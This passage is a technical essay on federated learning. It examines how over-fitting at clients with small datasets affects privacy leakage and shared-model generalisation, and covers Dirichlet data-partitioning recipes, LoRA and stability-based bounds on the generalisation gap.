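# How over-fitting on small client datasets affects privacy and generalisation in federated learning

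## Federated learning, local adaptation and clients with unequal data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the current model to the clients, which train it on their own records and send back only their changes to the model. The server combines these changes into a new version, the shared model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They proposed the method for phones, whose photographs and typed messages are valuable for training but often too private to collect.

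*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a large survey of the field, distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or similar devices, up to ten billion in total. Between 50 and 5,000 take part in each round, and any one device will probably take part only once. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100. The same ones can return in every round, so a hospital's records may be used in training hundreds of times.

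In both federated learning and local adaptation, some clients hold far more data than others. A client with very few records may over-fit, meaning that its training fits the model to those particular records rather than to the pattern behind them. This may expose the records and make the shared model worse for the other clients.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from the paper by McMahan and colleagues. Suppose there are K clients, client k holds n_k examples, and all the clients together hold n. Training tries to find parameters w that minimise

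$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w),\qquad F_k(w)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{P}_k}\ell(x_i,y_i;w).$$

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is for input x_i with correct label y_i. P_k is the set of client k's examples, and F_k is the average loss over them. The weights n_k/n make every example count equally, whichever client holds it.

A round begins when the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model w_t. Client k splits its n_k examples into batches of size B. For each batch b it takes one step of gradient descent, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. One pass over all the batches is an epoch, and the client trains for E epochs, which makes about E·n_k/B steps. It then returns its own version of the model, and the server averages what comes back:

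$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

S_t is the set of clients in the round. In this line, n counts only their examples, so the weights add up to one. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) normalise the weights the same way in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*.

With E = 5 and B = 10, a client with 600 examples takes 300 steps and a client with 60 takes 30. The small client usually changes the model less because it takes fewer steps. But both clients use each record five times, and all 30 of the small client's steps draw on the same 60 records. If only these two clients take part, the server gives the large client's model a weight of about 91% and the small client's model about 9%.

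Some versions of the algorithm use other weights. Chen (2025), in *Addressing Data Heterogeneity, Scarcity, and Training Efficiency in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, gives every client an equal weight of 1/K, but describes weighting by dataset size as the usual practice. Under equal weights, the client with 60 examples would supply half of the new model. The same over-fitted local model can therefore have almost no effect in one experiment and do real damage in another, so the weighting is one of the first things to check when two studies disagree. Chen also points out that under weighting by size, clients with a lot of data dominate the shared model, and rare patterns that only small clients hold may fade from it.

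### Two kinds of local adaptation

Local adaptation means training the shared model further on one client's data. It happens at two different times, and papers use "fine-tuning" for both.

Within a round, local adaptation is the client's part of federated averaging. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey by Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes this phase as the client fine-tuning the global model on its local dataset. The server then averages the result with those from other clients. If the client has over-fitted, some trace of the over-fitting reaches every other client in the next round.

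In personal fine-tuning, which Avent and colleagues call "local fine tuning", the server distributes the finished shared model after the last round, and each client trains it a little more on its own data before using it. If the adapted model stays on the device, over-fitting hurts only that client, through worse predictions on its own future data, and nobody else gets a model from which to extract the client's records. That changes if the client publishes its personal model or lets outsiders query it.

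An experiment on local fine-tuning does not settle much about repeated local training in federated rounds, or vice versa. A hospital that fine-tunes for twenty epochs and keeps the result faces a different risk from one that trains for two epochs in each of a hundred rounds and shares the result each time. The second hospital trains on each record 200 times, although the averaging between rounds keeps pulling its model back towards everyone else's.

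### How clients' data can differ

Data are IID, short for independent and identically distributed, when every client's examples are independent draws from one common distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels. Three departures from an even IID split matter here:

- **Quantity skew:** clients hold very different numbers of examples.
- **Label skew:** the mix of classes P(y) differs between clients, while examples of a given class look alike everywhere.
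- **Feature skew:** the inputs P(x) differ between clients, while the relation between input and label stays the same.

Suppose two hospitals train a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They use the same make of scanner and serve similar populations, and 2% of each hospital's images show the disease. One has 20,000 images and the other has 200. This is pure quantity skew, because only the number of patients differs. If the smaller hospital were a lung clinic where 30% of images show pneumonia, there would also be label skew. If its scanner came from another manufacturer and produced brighter images, that would add feature skew. Chen gives a similar example with MRI scanners.

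Even when two hospitals draw their data from the same distribution, the smaller sample can differ noticeably from that distribution by chance alone. The large hospital should have about 400 images with pneumonia, give or take 20. The small one should have about four, give or take two, so its observed rate could easily be 1% or 3%. The model trained there learns about pneumonia locally from only four or so patients.

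Researchers disagree about whether quantity skew counts as non-IID data. Li and colleagues list it among the non-IID settings, although they define it as clients having the same distribution but different amounts of data. McMahan and colleagues treat "non-IID" and "unbalanced" as separate properties. Avent and colleagues require only that the amounts differ, and they warn that real federated datasets probably mix several kinds of skew. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, is an example of such a mix. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that its writers contribute widely varying amounts and have distinct handwriting.

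Most experiments simulate clients by splitting an existing dataset by label, commonly with random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so a client may end up with both few examples and few classes. If its model then performs badly, the results don't show which of the two was the cause. This matters in practice because Li and colleagues, who compared four training algorithms on nine datasets, found label skew harder to handle than quantity skew.

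### Who can see what

Whether an over-fitted model leaks anything depends on who gets to look at it.

The server operator is best placed to learn about clients' data because, without further protection, they can read every update in every round. They can also compare each update with the model the server sent out to see how one client's data changed the parameters. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model, which may have a parameter for each word in its vocabulary that changes only if the user typed that word. The changed parameters would then show which words were in the user's recent messages.

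A client receives the shared model in each round it joins, but not other clients' individual updates. In a federation of two, however, a client that knows the averaging weights can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other client's update. With thousands of clients in a round, any one client's contribution is much harder to isolate.

An outsider sees the model only after its release. Usually the outsider has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read the predictions. If the model runs on users' phones, someone who takes full control of a phone can also read the parameters. Bai and colleagues stress that attackers inside the federation have an advantage because they can watch successive versions of the model as it learns. Pravija Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, add that a participant also controls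 its own local training, and a server can manipulate the shared model.

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers that one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates, so the server learns only the sum. Other clients and outsiders still see the same shared model, so the protocol does not protect against what the model itself reveals.

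### Measuring over-fitting, and the case of LoRA

The training loss is the average loss on the examples the model trained on; for client k it is F_k(w). The test loss is the average loss on examples the model has not seen. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two, or the corresponding difference in accuracy. If a model classifies 99% of a hospital's training images correctly but only 81% of new images from the same hospital, the gap is 18 percentage points, and the model has over-fitted.

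Over-fitting should be measured on unseen data from the same hospital, because poor results on another hospital's images may come from a different scanner or mix of patients, even if the model has no generalisation gap. A federated experiment therefore needs at least two tests, one on unseen data from a client that took part in training, to detect over-fitting, and one on clients that took no part, to measure how well the model works on their data. McMahan and colleagues ran the second kind of test on their largest language model, which they trained on social-media posts and tested on posts by other people.

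Clients rarely train all the parameters of a large model. They commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W, adds to it the product BA of two much thinner matrices, and trains only those two. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the client trains about 65,500 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes a federated version in which the instruction data stay on the device and clients send only the LoRA parameters to the server.

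*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) lists combining the clients' matrices among the difficulties of using LoRA in this setting, along with interference between the two matrices, A and B, when both train at once. Averaging can fail even when the matrices are single numbers. If one client has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = −1 and A = −1, both have learned the same change, BA = 1. But a server that averages the B's and the A's separately gets zero for each, so the change is lost.

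LoRA trains so few parameters that a client might seem to have little room to store its records in them. Consistent with this, Bossy, Vignoud and Rabbani (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, found that LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten. However, LoRA does not guarantee privacy. Ritik K. (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, recovered private images from LoRA updates in a setting where the server could read each client's update.

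### The claim, link by link

The worry about small clients is really a chain of claims:

1. **Small dataset to over-fitting.** Training on few examples leaves a large generalisation gap on that client's data.
2. **Over-fitting to memorisation.** The model's output on a record comes to depend on that record having been in the training set.
3. **Memorisation to leakage.** Someone with access to the updates or the model can work out that a record was there, which client held it, or what it contained.
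4. **Over-fitting to a weaker shared model.** The server averages local models that have fitted the accidents of a few records, and the result does worse on new clients and new tasks.

The first three links make up the privacy argument. The argument about generalisation needs only the first and the last.

The literature supports parts of the chain, but often leaves the cause open. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, write that the tweet collection Sentiment140 makes local models prone to over-fitting and hinders generalisation across clients. They attribute this to short, noisy texts, a changing vocabulary and strong differences between users. The amount of data per user may well also contribute.

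Some evidence also goes against the chain, including results from the paper that started the field. McMahan and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits for 20 epochs, roughly the point at which such models begin to over-fit. When both started from the same initial parameters, their average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set of digits than either model, so averaging had undone at least some of the local damage. They add in a footnote that unbalanced versions of their image datasets were slightly easier for federated averaging than balanced ones. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) similarly found that quantity skew did not change the final model's accuracy or the number of rounds it needed, whichever aggregation algorithm the server used.

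These results are evidence against the fourth link, at least where clients differ only in how much data they have. They provide little evidence about the first three, because they measure the shared model and not the gap at the smallest client or the contents of its update. The shared model could be unharmed even if the update from the hospital with 200 images reveals information about its patients to the server. Each link therefore needs a separate test, ideally one that varies the number of examples while keeping the mix of labels fixed.

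## How experiments simulate unequal clients with the Dirichlet distribution

Researchers need to control which client holds which examples if they want to vary the number of examples while keeping the mix of labels fixed. Data from real clients rarely allow this and are hard to obtain under privacy rules, so most experiments divide up a public dataset instead. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equally common classes, such as ships and cats. Researchers use the Dirichlet distribution in at least three ways to divide the images among clients, and the same setting can produce equal clients in one paper and extremely unequal ones in another.

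### The Dirichlet distribution and alpha

The Dirichlet distribution generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. For five clients, one draw might be 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3%, to take an example from Nguyen and colleagues. In its symmetric form, the distribution treats all N entries of the list alike, and a single positive number, the concentration parameter α (alpha), sets how uneven the lists tend to be. The probability density of a list x₁, …, x_N is

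$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)\propto\prod_{j=1}^{N}x_j^{\alpha-1}.$$

At α = 1 the density is flat, so every list is equally likely. A larger α favours lists with nearly equal entries. Below 1 the exponent is negative and the density piles up near zero, so most entries are tiny and a few are large. Each entry has the mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}[x_j]=\frac{1}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(x_j)=\frac{N-1}{N^2(N\alpha+1)}.$$

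Each entry in a ten-entry Dirichlet draw averages 10%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points at α = 10 and 21 points at α = 0.1.

### Three recipes that share the name

In the **class-mix recipe**, the experimenter fixes the size of each client's dataset, then draws its mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, gave each of 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images, so there was no quantity skew. A client's class proportions q come from Dir(αp), where p is the class mix of the whole population. As α grows, every client's mix approaches p, and as α shrinks towards zero, each client ends up with a single class.

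In the **class-splitting recipe**, the experimenter draws a list of proportions over the clients from a Dirichlet distribution for each class, then divides that class's examples accordingly. The total number of examples per client isn't fixed, so a client that gets a large share of several classes becomes a large client. Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) used this method with α = 0.5 in *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks*. They point out that both client sizes and class proportions are unbalanced, and that some clients may have no examples of certain classes.

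In the **size-only recipe**, a single Dirichlet draw sets each client's share of the dataset, and the class mix varies between clients only by chance. Li and colleagues use this recipe for their quantity-skew experiments. They also use the class-splitting recipe, which they classify as label skew, although it makes client sizes unequal too.

Two papers that both draw a class mix for each client may still use different scales for α. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by p, so with ten equally common classes, each class gets a parameter of α/10. Their α = 1 therefore corresponds to α = 0.1 in a paper that uses α directly as each class's parameter.

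### How uneven the client sizes become

A useful measure of quantity skew is the relative spread of client sizes, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It follows from the variance above. Suppose there are N clients and n examples in C equally common classes, so that each class has n/C examples. Under the class-splitting recipe, client j receives a proportion p_cj of class c, and its size is

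$$n_j=\frac{n}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_{cj}.$$

The average size is n/N. The draws for different classes are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(n_j)=\frac{n^2}{C^2}\cdot C\cdot\frac{N-1}{N^2(N\alpha+1)}.$$

Taking the square root and dividing by n/N gives

$$\text{relative spread}=\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{C(N\alpha+1)}}.$$

The size-only recipe makes one draw where class-splitting makes C, so its relative spread is the same expression with C = 1:

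$$\text{relative spread}=\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N\alpha+1}}.$$

For 100 clients, the formulas give these values:

| α | Class-mix, equal sizes | Class-splitting, 10 classes | Class-splitting, 100 classes | Size-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

With CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, the average client has 500 images. Under class-splitting at α = 0.1, client sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so about 9% of clients have fewer than 50 images and about 2% have fewer than ten. Under the size-only recipe at the same α, about 45% of clients would be allocated less than one image, while a few would hold thousands.

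Client sizes also vary less when there are more classes, because each client's large and small draws average out. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, while keeping α at 0.1 cuts the relative spread in client sizes from 0.95 to 0.30. If an attack works differently on the two datasets, this change is one possible reason.

The number of clients also affects the spread, though less under class-splitting. Li and colleagues use ten clients by default. With ten clients and α = 0.1, the spread is 0.67 for class-splitting on ten classes and 2.1 for the size-only recipe. But the average client has 5,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 500, which probably matters more for over-fitting. When Yurochkin and colleagues divided the same data among more clients, each client had fewer examples and the local models became worse.

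### What else changes when alpha falls

Suppose an experiment uses the class-splitting recipe with 100 clients and ten classes, and lowers α from 10 to 0.1. The relative spread of client sizes rises from 0.10 to 0.95, and the most common class's share of a typical client's data rises from about 15% to about two-thirds. If an attack then succeeds more often, either change could be the cause.

A client with 20 images may memorise them, but a client of any size may also reveal something through a skewed class mix. In source inference, the attacker tries to find out which client a known training record came from, and label skew can help even without memorisation. If one client holds nearly all the ship images, an attacker who knows the clients' class mixes can attribute every ship to that client and will usually be right.

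Comparing small and large clients within one class-splitting partition is somewhat better than comparing partitions with different values of α. When there are many clients and α is not too small, a client's size is almost independent of its class proportions. This is because the Dirichlet distribution can be built from gamma variables, and the sum of independent gamma variables with the same scale is independent of their proportions. With ten clients and α = 0.1, this near-independence no longer holds, because a client tends to get either most of a class or almost none of it. The largest clients are then those that got most of several classes, and many small clients have only one or two classes.

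Recent papers often present α as a single scale of difficulty. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) plots the performance of several federated LoRA methods against "increasing data heterogeneity (smaller Dirichlet α)" and finds that existing methods degrade sharply. Under the class-mix recipe with equal client sizes, label skew would cause that decline, while under class-splitting some of it could come from unequal client sizes.

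Sometimes a reported statistic helps to identify the scale of α. In *Q-LocalAdam*, a study of training on devices with little memory, Waykole and Lone (2026) report that at α = 0.1 the most common class makes up 65.7% of a client's CIFAR-10 data on average. That fits a parameter of 0.1 for each class, whereas the scale of Hsu and colleagues would give an average above 90%. The statistic does not show how much the clients differ in size, because class-mix and class-splitting partitions can have similar class proportions.

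Some experiments use more than one α. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) divides the training set into equal parts and partitions each part with a different α. One of its CIFAR-10 experiments, with 50 clients, combines values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues found values from 0.01 to 10,000 across the literature. Their overview groups Dirichlet experiments into bands by α, but two studies in the same band may have very different client sizes.

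### Minimum sizes in the software

An experiment's partition also depends on its code. Flower, a widely used open-source framework for federated learning, includes a class-splitting tool that repeats the sampling if any client falls below a minimum size, according to the documentation page *flwr datasets.partitioner.DirichletPartitioner*. An example in Flower's source code sets the minimum at ten.

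Such a rule has little effect when α is large, but at low α it changes which partitions can occur. With 100 clients, CIFAR-10 and α = 0.1, only about one draw in seven would give every client at least ten images. The tool would discard the other six, which contain the clients most likely to over-fit. With the size-only recipe at the same α, more than half the clients would typically have fewer than ten images, so a program that redrew until every client had at least ten would effectively never finish.

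Other libraries have different rules. p2pfl, a library for decentralised learning, has a partitioner modelled on Flower's, but its default minimum is two examples per client. In the same example, about two draws in three would meet that minimum. Two researchers could therefore both report α = 0.1 and have smallest clients of quite different sizes. The Vector Institute's `fl4health.utils.partitioners` module can apply a minimum to each class at each client, which limits label skew as well as quantity skew. Its sample configuration has ten classes and a minimum of two examples per class, so every client has at least 20 examples and no class is missing. It uses a concentration parameter of 10 and allows up to five retries. At 0.1, with the same 10,000 examples and ten clients, about half of all client-class combinations would have fewer than two examples, and five retries would almost certainly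 fail.

Flower's tool also has an option called self-balancing, which stops giving examples to a client once it has more than the average number. Later examples go to clients still below the average, so the relative spread of client sizes is lower than the formula predicts. The option can also increase label skew, because a client that reaches the average early gets nothing from the classes that come later. According to the documentation, the original paper's code balanced clients this way, "although not mentioned in paper itself". Someone who reimplemented the method from the paper alone would therefore get clients of more unequal size than those in the original experiments.

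A minimum client size is practical because a client with two images can hardly supply both a training set and a test set, and an empty client contributes nothing. But a study of small clients should report the minimum and the size of its smallest client, because its conclusions do not extend below that size.

### Separating quantity from label mix

A crossed design can separate the effects of unequal client sizes (quantity skew) from those of unequal class mixes (label skew). Its four conditions combine equal or unequal sizes with equal or unequal mixes. The total amount of data, the number of clients and the training settings stay the same throughout. If leakage rises when only the sizes become unequal, quantity skew is the cause. If making both unequal raises leakage by much more than the two separate increases combined, the two skews reinforce each other.

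Few experiments do this. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) found no consensus on which partitions are enough to test a new method, and warned that focusing heavily on label skew may lead researchers to overlook other kinds. *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) leaves out quantity skew because two earlier studies found that it did not hurt performance. This is reasonable in a study of accuracy but would be a poor choice in a study of privacy.

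Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025) ran all four conditions in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, although they measured accuracy and not leakage. In simpler class-mix partitions, each client draws its mix independently, so the clients together may need 5,600 images of ships when the dataset has only 5,000. To avoid this while keeping client sizes equal, Hussaini and colleagues adjust the draws with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. It alternately rescales the table of clients and classes to give all clients the same total and to use up each class exactly, until both conditions hold. The result is as close as possible to the original draws in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

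With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, federated averaging produced shared models with these average accuracies over three runs:

| | Equal class mixes | Unequal class mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | 64.8% | 62.3% |
| Unequal sizes | 67.1% | 62.8% |

Unequal class mixes lowered the shared model's accuracy by 2.5 points when clients' datasets were the same size and by 4.3 points when they were not. Unequal sizes did not lower accuracy, whether the class mixes were equal or unequal. These results are harder to interpret because Hussaini and colleagues state an objective that weights clients by size, but the pseudocode for their own variant of federated averaging weights all clients equally.

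When only dataset sizes became unequal, clients that trained alone saw their average accuracy on their own test data fall from 36.2% to 33.0%. When sizes and class mixes both became unequal, it rose to 47.3%. A client with a lopsided class mix has an easier task, because it can do well by recognising a few common classes. An experiment that varied sizes and class mixes only together would have missed the harm from unequal sizes and suggested that unequal clients train better local models.

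With Flower's `flwr_datasets.partitioner.InnerDirichletPartitioner`, the user supplies a list of client sizes and the program draws only the class mixes. Flower's example uses ten clients with 6,000 examples each, but the sizes can also differ widely. A researcher could therefore vary α and the client sizes independently.

Researchers should also check that clients' class mixes really are equal in the conditions meant to make them equal. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) measures label skew by summing the absolute differences between a client's class proportions and the population's, which gives a score between 0 and 2. With ten equally common classes, a client that has only one class scores 1.8. But a client whose examples are drawn at random from the whole population still scores about 0.70 on average with ten examples, and about 0.24 with 100.

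To prevent this chance label skew, the experimenter can give every client exactly the same class proportions. This works only if each client has at least as many examples as there are classes. The paper also weights clients by size when it averages the measure, so the smallest clients barely affect the reported figure. A study of small clients should report the measure for them separately.

### Natural partitions

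The alternative to a synthetic split is a natural partition, which keeps each record with the writer, user or hospital it came from. Nguyen and colleagues list several examples, including LEAF, a collection of federated benchmarks that splits tweets by user and celebrity photographs by the person shown, and FLamby, which splits medical data by site. Natural partitions preserve features that a Dirichlet draw leaves out, such as a long tail of very small clients, or a link between the amount and type of data a client has, as when a small clinic treats only one specialty.

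Li and colleagues argue for synthetic partitions because researchers can measure and control the imbalance and choose the number of clients. They accept that these partitions may not capture real distributions. They also examined natural data from Criteo, a dataset of clicks on online advertisements. With each user as a client, ten users differed in both their number of records and their share of clicks. Because both vary, researchers can use such data to find that small clients leak more, but they can't easily tell why.

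A natural dataset does not guarantee natural client sizes either. Li and colleagues divide the writers in FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, randomly and in equal numbers among the clients. With their default of ten clients, each has about 34,000 training images, and the differences in how much individual writers contributed largely average out. Waykole and Lone partition motion-sensor data naturally, treating nine people's phones and watches as 18 clients. But they cap each client at 1,500 training samples to limit memory and computation, which removes any differences in size above that cap.

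Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that partition data using a fixed α. They argue that these partitions mainly change label proportions and do not adequately model the long tail of client sizes or clients joining and leaving. As a result, training often looks faster and smoother than in real deployments, and experiments can overestimate accuracy. They recommend natural partitions as the main test and Dirichlet partitions for controlled comparisons. Papers should report α, the random seeds, the classes each client holds and a histogram of client sizes.

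They also recommend a minimum number of samples per client and class. That makes sense for tests of convergence, but in a study of over-fitting it could exclude the clients of most interest. They describe another approach that could keep such clients and still allow large simulations. Researchers fit a mixture of Dirichlet-multinomial distributions, a model of class counts, to what they observe in live federated systems, then draw simulated clients from the fitted model and use them to divide up a public dataset.

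## Why small local datasets lead to over-fitting and memorisation

A client may hold only 20 images and still train a network with more than a million parameters. Such a network can fit all 20 exactly, whatever their labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this on a far larger scale by training standard image networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random labels. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images but about 10% on new images, the same as guessing among ten classes.

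They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any outputs on n different inputs of d numbers each. The first d parameters project the inputs onto a line, in a direction that gives each input its own position. The next n place a hinge just before each position, and the last n set how much the output's slope changes at each hinge. A hinge affects only the points to its right, so the outputs can be corrected one at a time from left to right. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 3,112 parameters are enough to fit any outputs on 20 different images.

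A network that starts from random parameters may need many passes over the data to fit it exactly. A pretrained model usually needs fewer, because it already turns inputs into features that distinguish examples. If its last layer receives 512 features per image, that layer alone can normally fit any labelling of 20 images. In federated learning, the shared model is in effect pretrained after the first few rounds. Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping*, logged clients' training loss after each local epoch. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, each epoch typically reduced the loss by about a third as much as the previous one. If that ratio stayed constant, three epochs would achieve about 96% of the reduction possible with unlimited training.

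Small adapters also appear to have enough capacity to memorise a small client dataset. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. Neither figure comes from LoRA adapters, but if they carried over, an adapter with 65,500 parameters could hold roughly 50,000 to 240,000 bits. Twenty labels from ten classes take only 66 bits. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until their capacity is full and memorise less as they begin to generalise. A few dozen short records would not come close to filling the adapter's estimated capacity.

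A model can fit its training data exactly without a large generalisation gap. When trained on the correct labels, the Inception network fitted all 50,000 images and classified 86–89% of new ones correctly. But far more functions fit 20 examples than fit 50,000, and most of them predict badly on other data. How long a client's model trains partly determines how far it moves towards one of these functions.

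### A bound on the generalisation gap

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used the number of training steps to bound the generalisation gap. Their proof uses uniform stability. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most ε. They proved that the expected generalisation gap is then at most ε.

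Their simplest result requires the loss to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and the gradient's length must never exceed L. The learning rate η must be at most 2/β.

Imagine training two copies of a model side by side, on two datasets of n examples that differ in a single example. Both copies start from the same parameters and pick examples in the same order. At each step there are two possibilities:

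- With probability 1 − 1/n, the algorithm picks an example that both datasets contain. Both copies then take a step on the same convex function, which cannot push them further apart.
- With probability 1/n, it picks the example that differs. Each copy moves by at most ηL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. After T steps it is at most 2ηLT/n, and because the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance,

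$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2L^2\eta T}{n}.$$

The theorem covers one example per step, but the argument extends to batches of size B. A batch contains the differing example with probability B/n, and that example supplies only 1/B of the average gradient, so the expected growth per step is still at most 2ηL/n.

Federated averaging normally fixes the number of epochs E, so T = E·n/B and n cancels:

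$$\frac{2L^2\eta}{n}\cdot\frac{En}{B}=\frac{2L^2\eta E}{B}.$$

A client with a hundredth of the data takes a hundredth of the steps, so its bound is the same. But if a client has fewer examples than the batch size, its whole dataset forms a single batch. It then takes one step per epoch, and the bound becomes 2L²ηE/n, which grows as n shrinks. The bound also grows in proportion to 1/n when the number of steps is fixed.

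Here are the bounds for two clients, one with 20 examples and one with 2,000:

| Training schedule | 20 examples | 2,000 examples | Ratio of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs, batches of 10 | 10 steps, L²η | 1,000 steps, L²η | 1 |
| 5 epochs, batches of 50 | 5 steps, 0.5 L²η | 200 steps, 0.2 L²η | 2.5 |
| 1,000 steps, batches of 10 | 1,000 steps, 100 L²η | 1,000 steps, L²η | 100 |

With 1,000 steps for everyone, the small client uses each record 500 times and the large client uses each record five times.

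Hardt and colleagues also give a bound for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount γ everywhere. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, makes a convex loss strongly convex. The bound is 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts. If both clients train to convergence with the same penalty, the small client's bound is again 100 times larger.

### Where the bound stops being informative

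These are upper bounds, so two clients with the same bound can have very different gaps. In the first row of the table, this argument gives no reason to expect clients with 20 and 2,000 examples to over-fit differently, but they still might.

Neural networks also have non-convex losses, and for these Hardt and colleagues prove a weaker result. It requires a learning rate that shrinks at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number and c a constant. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

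$$\frac{T^{\,1-1/(\beta c+1)}}{n}.$$

When both clients train for the same fixed number of epochs, T is proportional to n, and the bound is proportional to n to the power −1/(βc + 1). The small client's bound is then ten times larger if βc = 1, but only about 1.6 times larger if βc = 9. Many federated experiments keep the learning rate constant within a round, which this theorem does not cover.

A more basic objection, from Zhang and colleagues, is that uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for CIFAR-10 with correct labels as with random ones. Yet the Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points with correct labels and 90 with random labels. Feldman (2019) adds in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an algorithm that always fits its training data perfectly cannot have useful uniform stability. The bound is therefore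 most informative for short training, and is of little use for a client that trains until it makes no errors on its training data.

The bound also assumes that the starting model does not depend on the client's data, which is true only the first time a client takes part. *Rethinking the Personalized Relaxed Initialization in the Federated Learning* (2026) applies stability analysis to a whole federation. Its bound depends on the total number of examples, the number of rounds and the number of local steps, and local training makes the shared model less stable. However, the analysis assumes that every client has the same number of examples, so it doesn't cover a client with unusually few.

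### Training schedules that make small clients over-fit more

The clearest risk comes from training every client for a fixed number of steps, because clients with less data repeat each record more often. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained each of four clients for 200 steps per round. Their clients had enough text to use each record only once in the whole experiment. With batches of ten, a client with 20 records would have used each one 100 times in every round.

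**Training to convergence** also leads to over-fitting, because a client that stops only when its training loss stops falling will fit whatever is peculiar to its records. Stopping when the loss on held-out data begins to rise is a standard remedy, but a client with 20 records that holds out 10% has only two records for measuring that loss. Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of early stopping separately at each client and found it unstable.

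Training for **many rounds** adds passes over every client's data, whatever its size. If small clients train more per record within each round, for example because they have less than one batch of data, that difference grows with each round. Averaging between rounds partly undoes it, especially if the server weights clients by size.

Long fine-tuning after the last round has no such correction, so training for a fixed number of steps or to convergence is particularly risky then.

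Extra local epochs also become less useful as federated training goes on. In Xiao and colleagues' method, a client keeps training while the expected fall in its training loss outweighs a penalty for moving further from the shared model. On CIFAR-10, clients ran an average of 3.8 epochs in the first hundred rounds and 2.0 in the last hundred. On FEMNIST, the average fell from 7.4 to 4.7. The number of epochs was only weakly correlated with the number of examples a client held (−0.17 and −0.09), with smaller clients tending to train slightly longer. That makes sense for a rule based on training loss, but a rule designed to prevent over-fitting would make smaller clients train for fewer epochs.

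### How memorisation differs from over-fitting

Over-fitting is a property of a model's average performance, whereas memorisation concerns individual records. Feldman defines the memorisation of example i in a dataset S by a training algorithm A as

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

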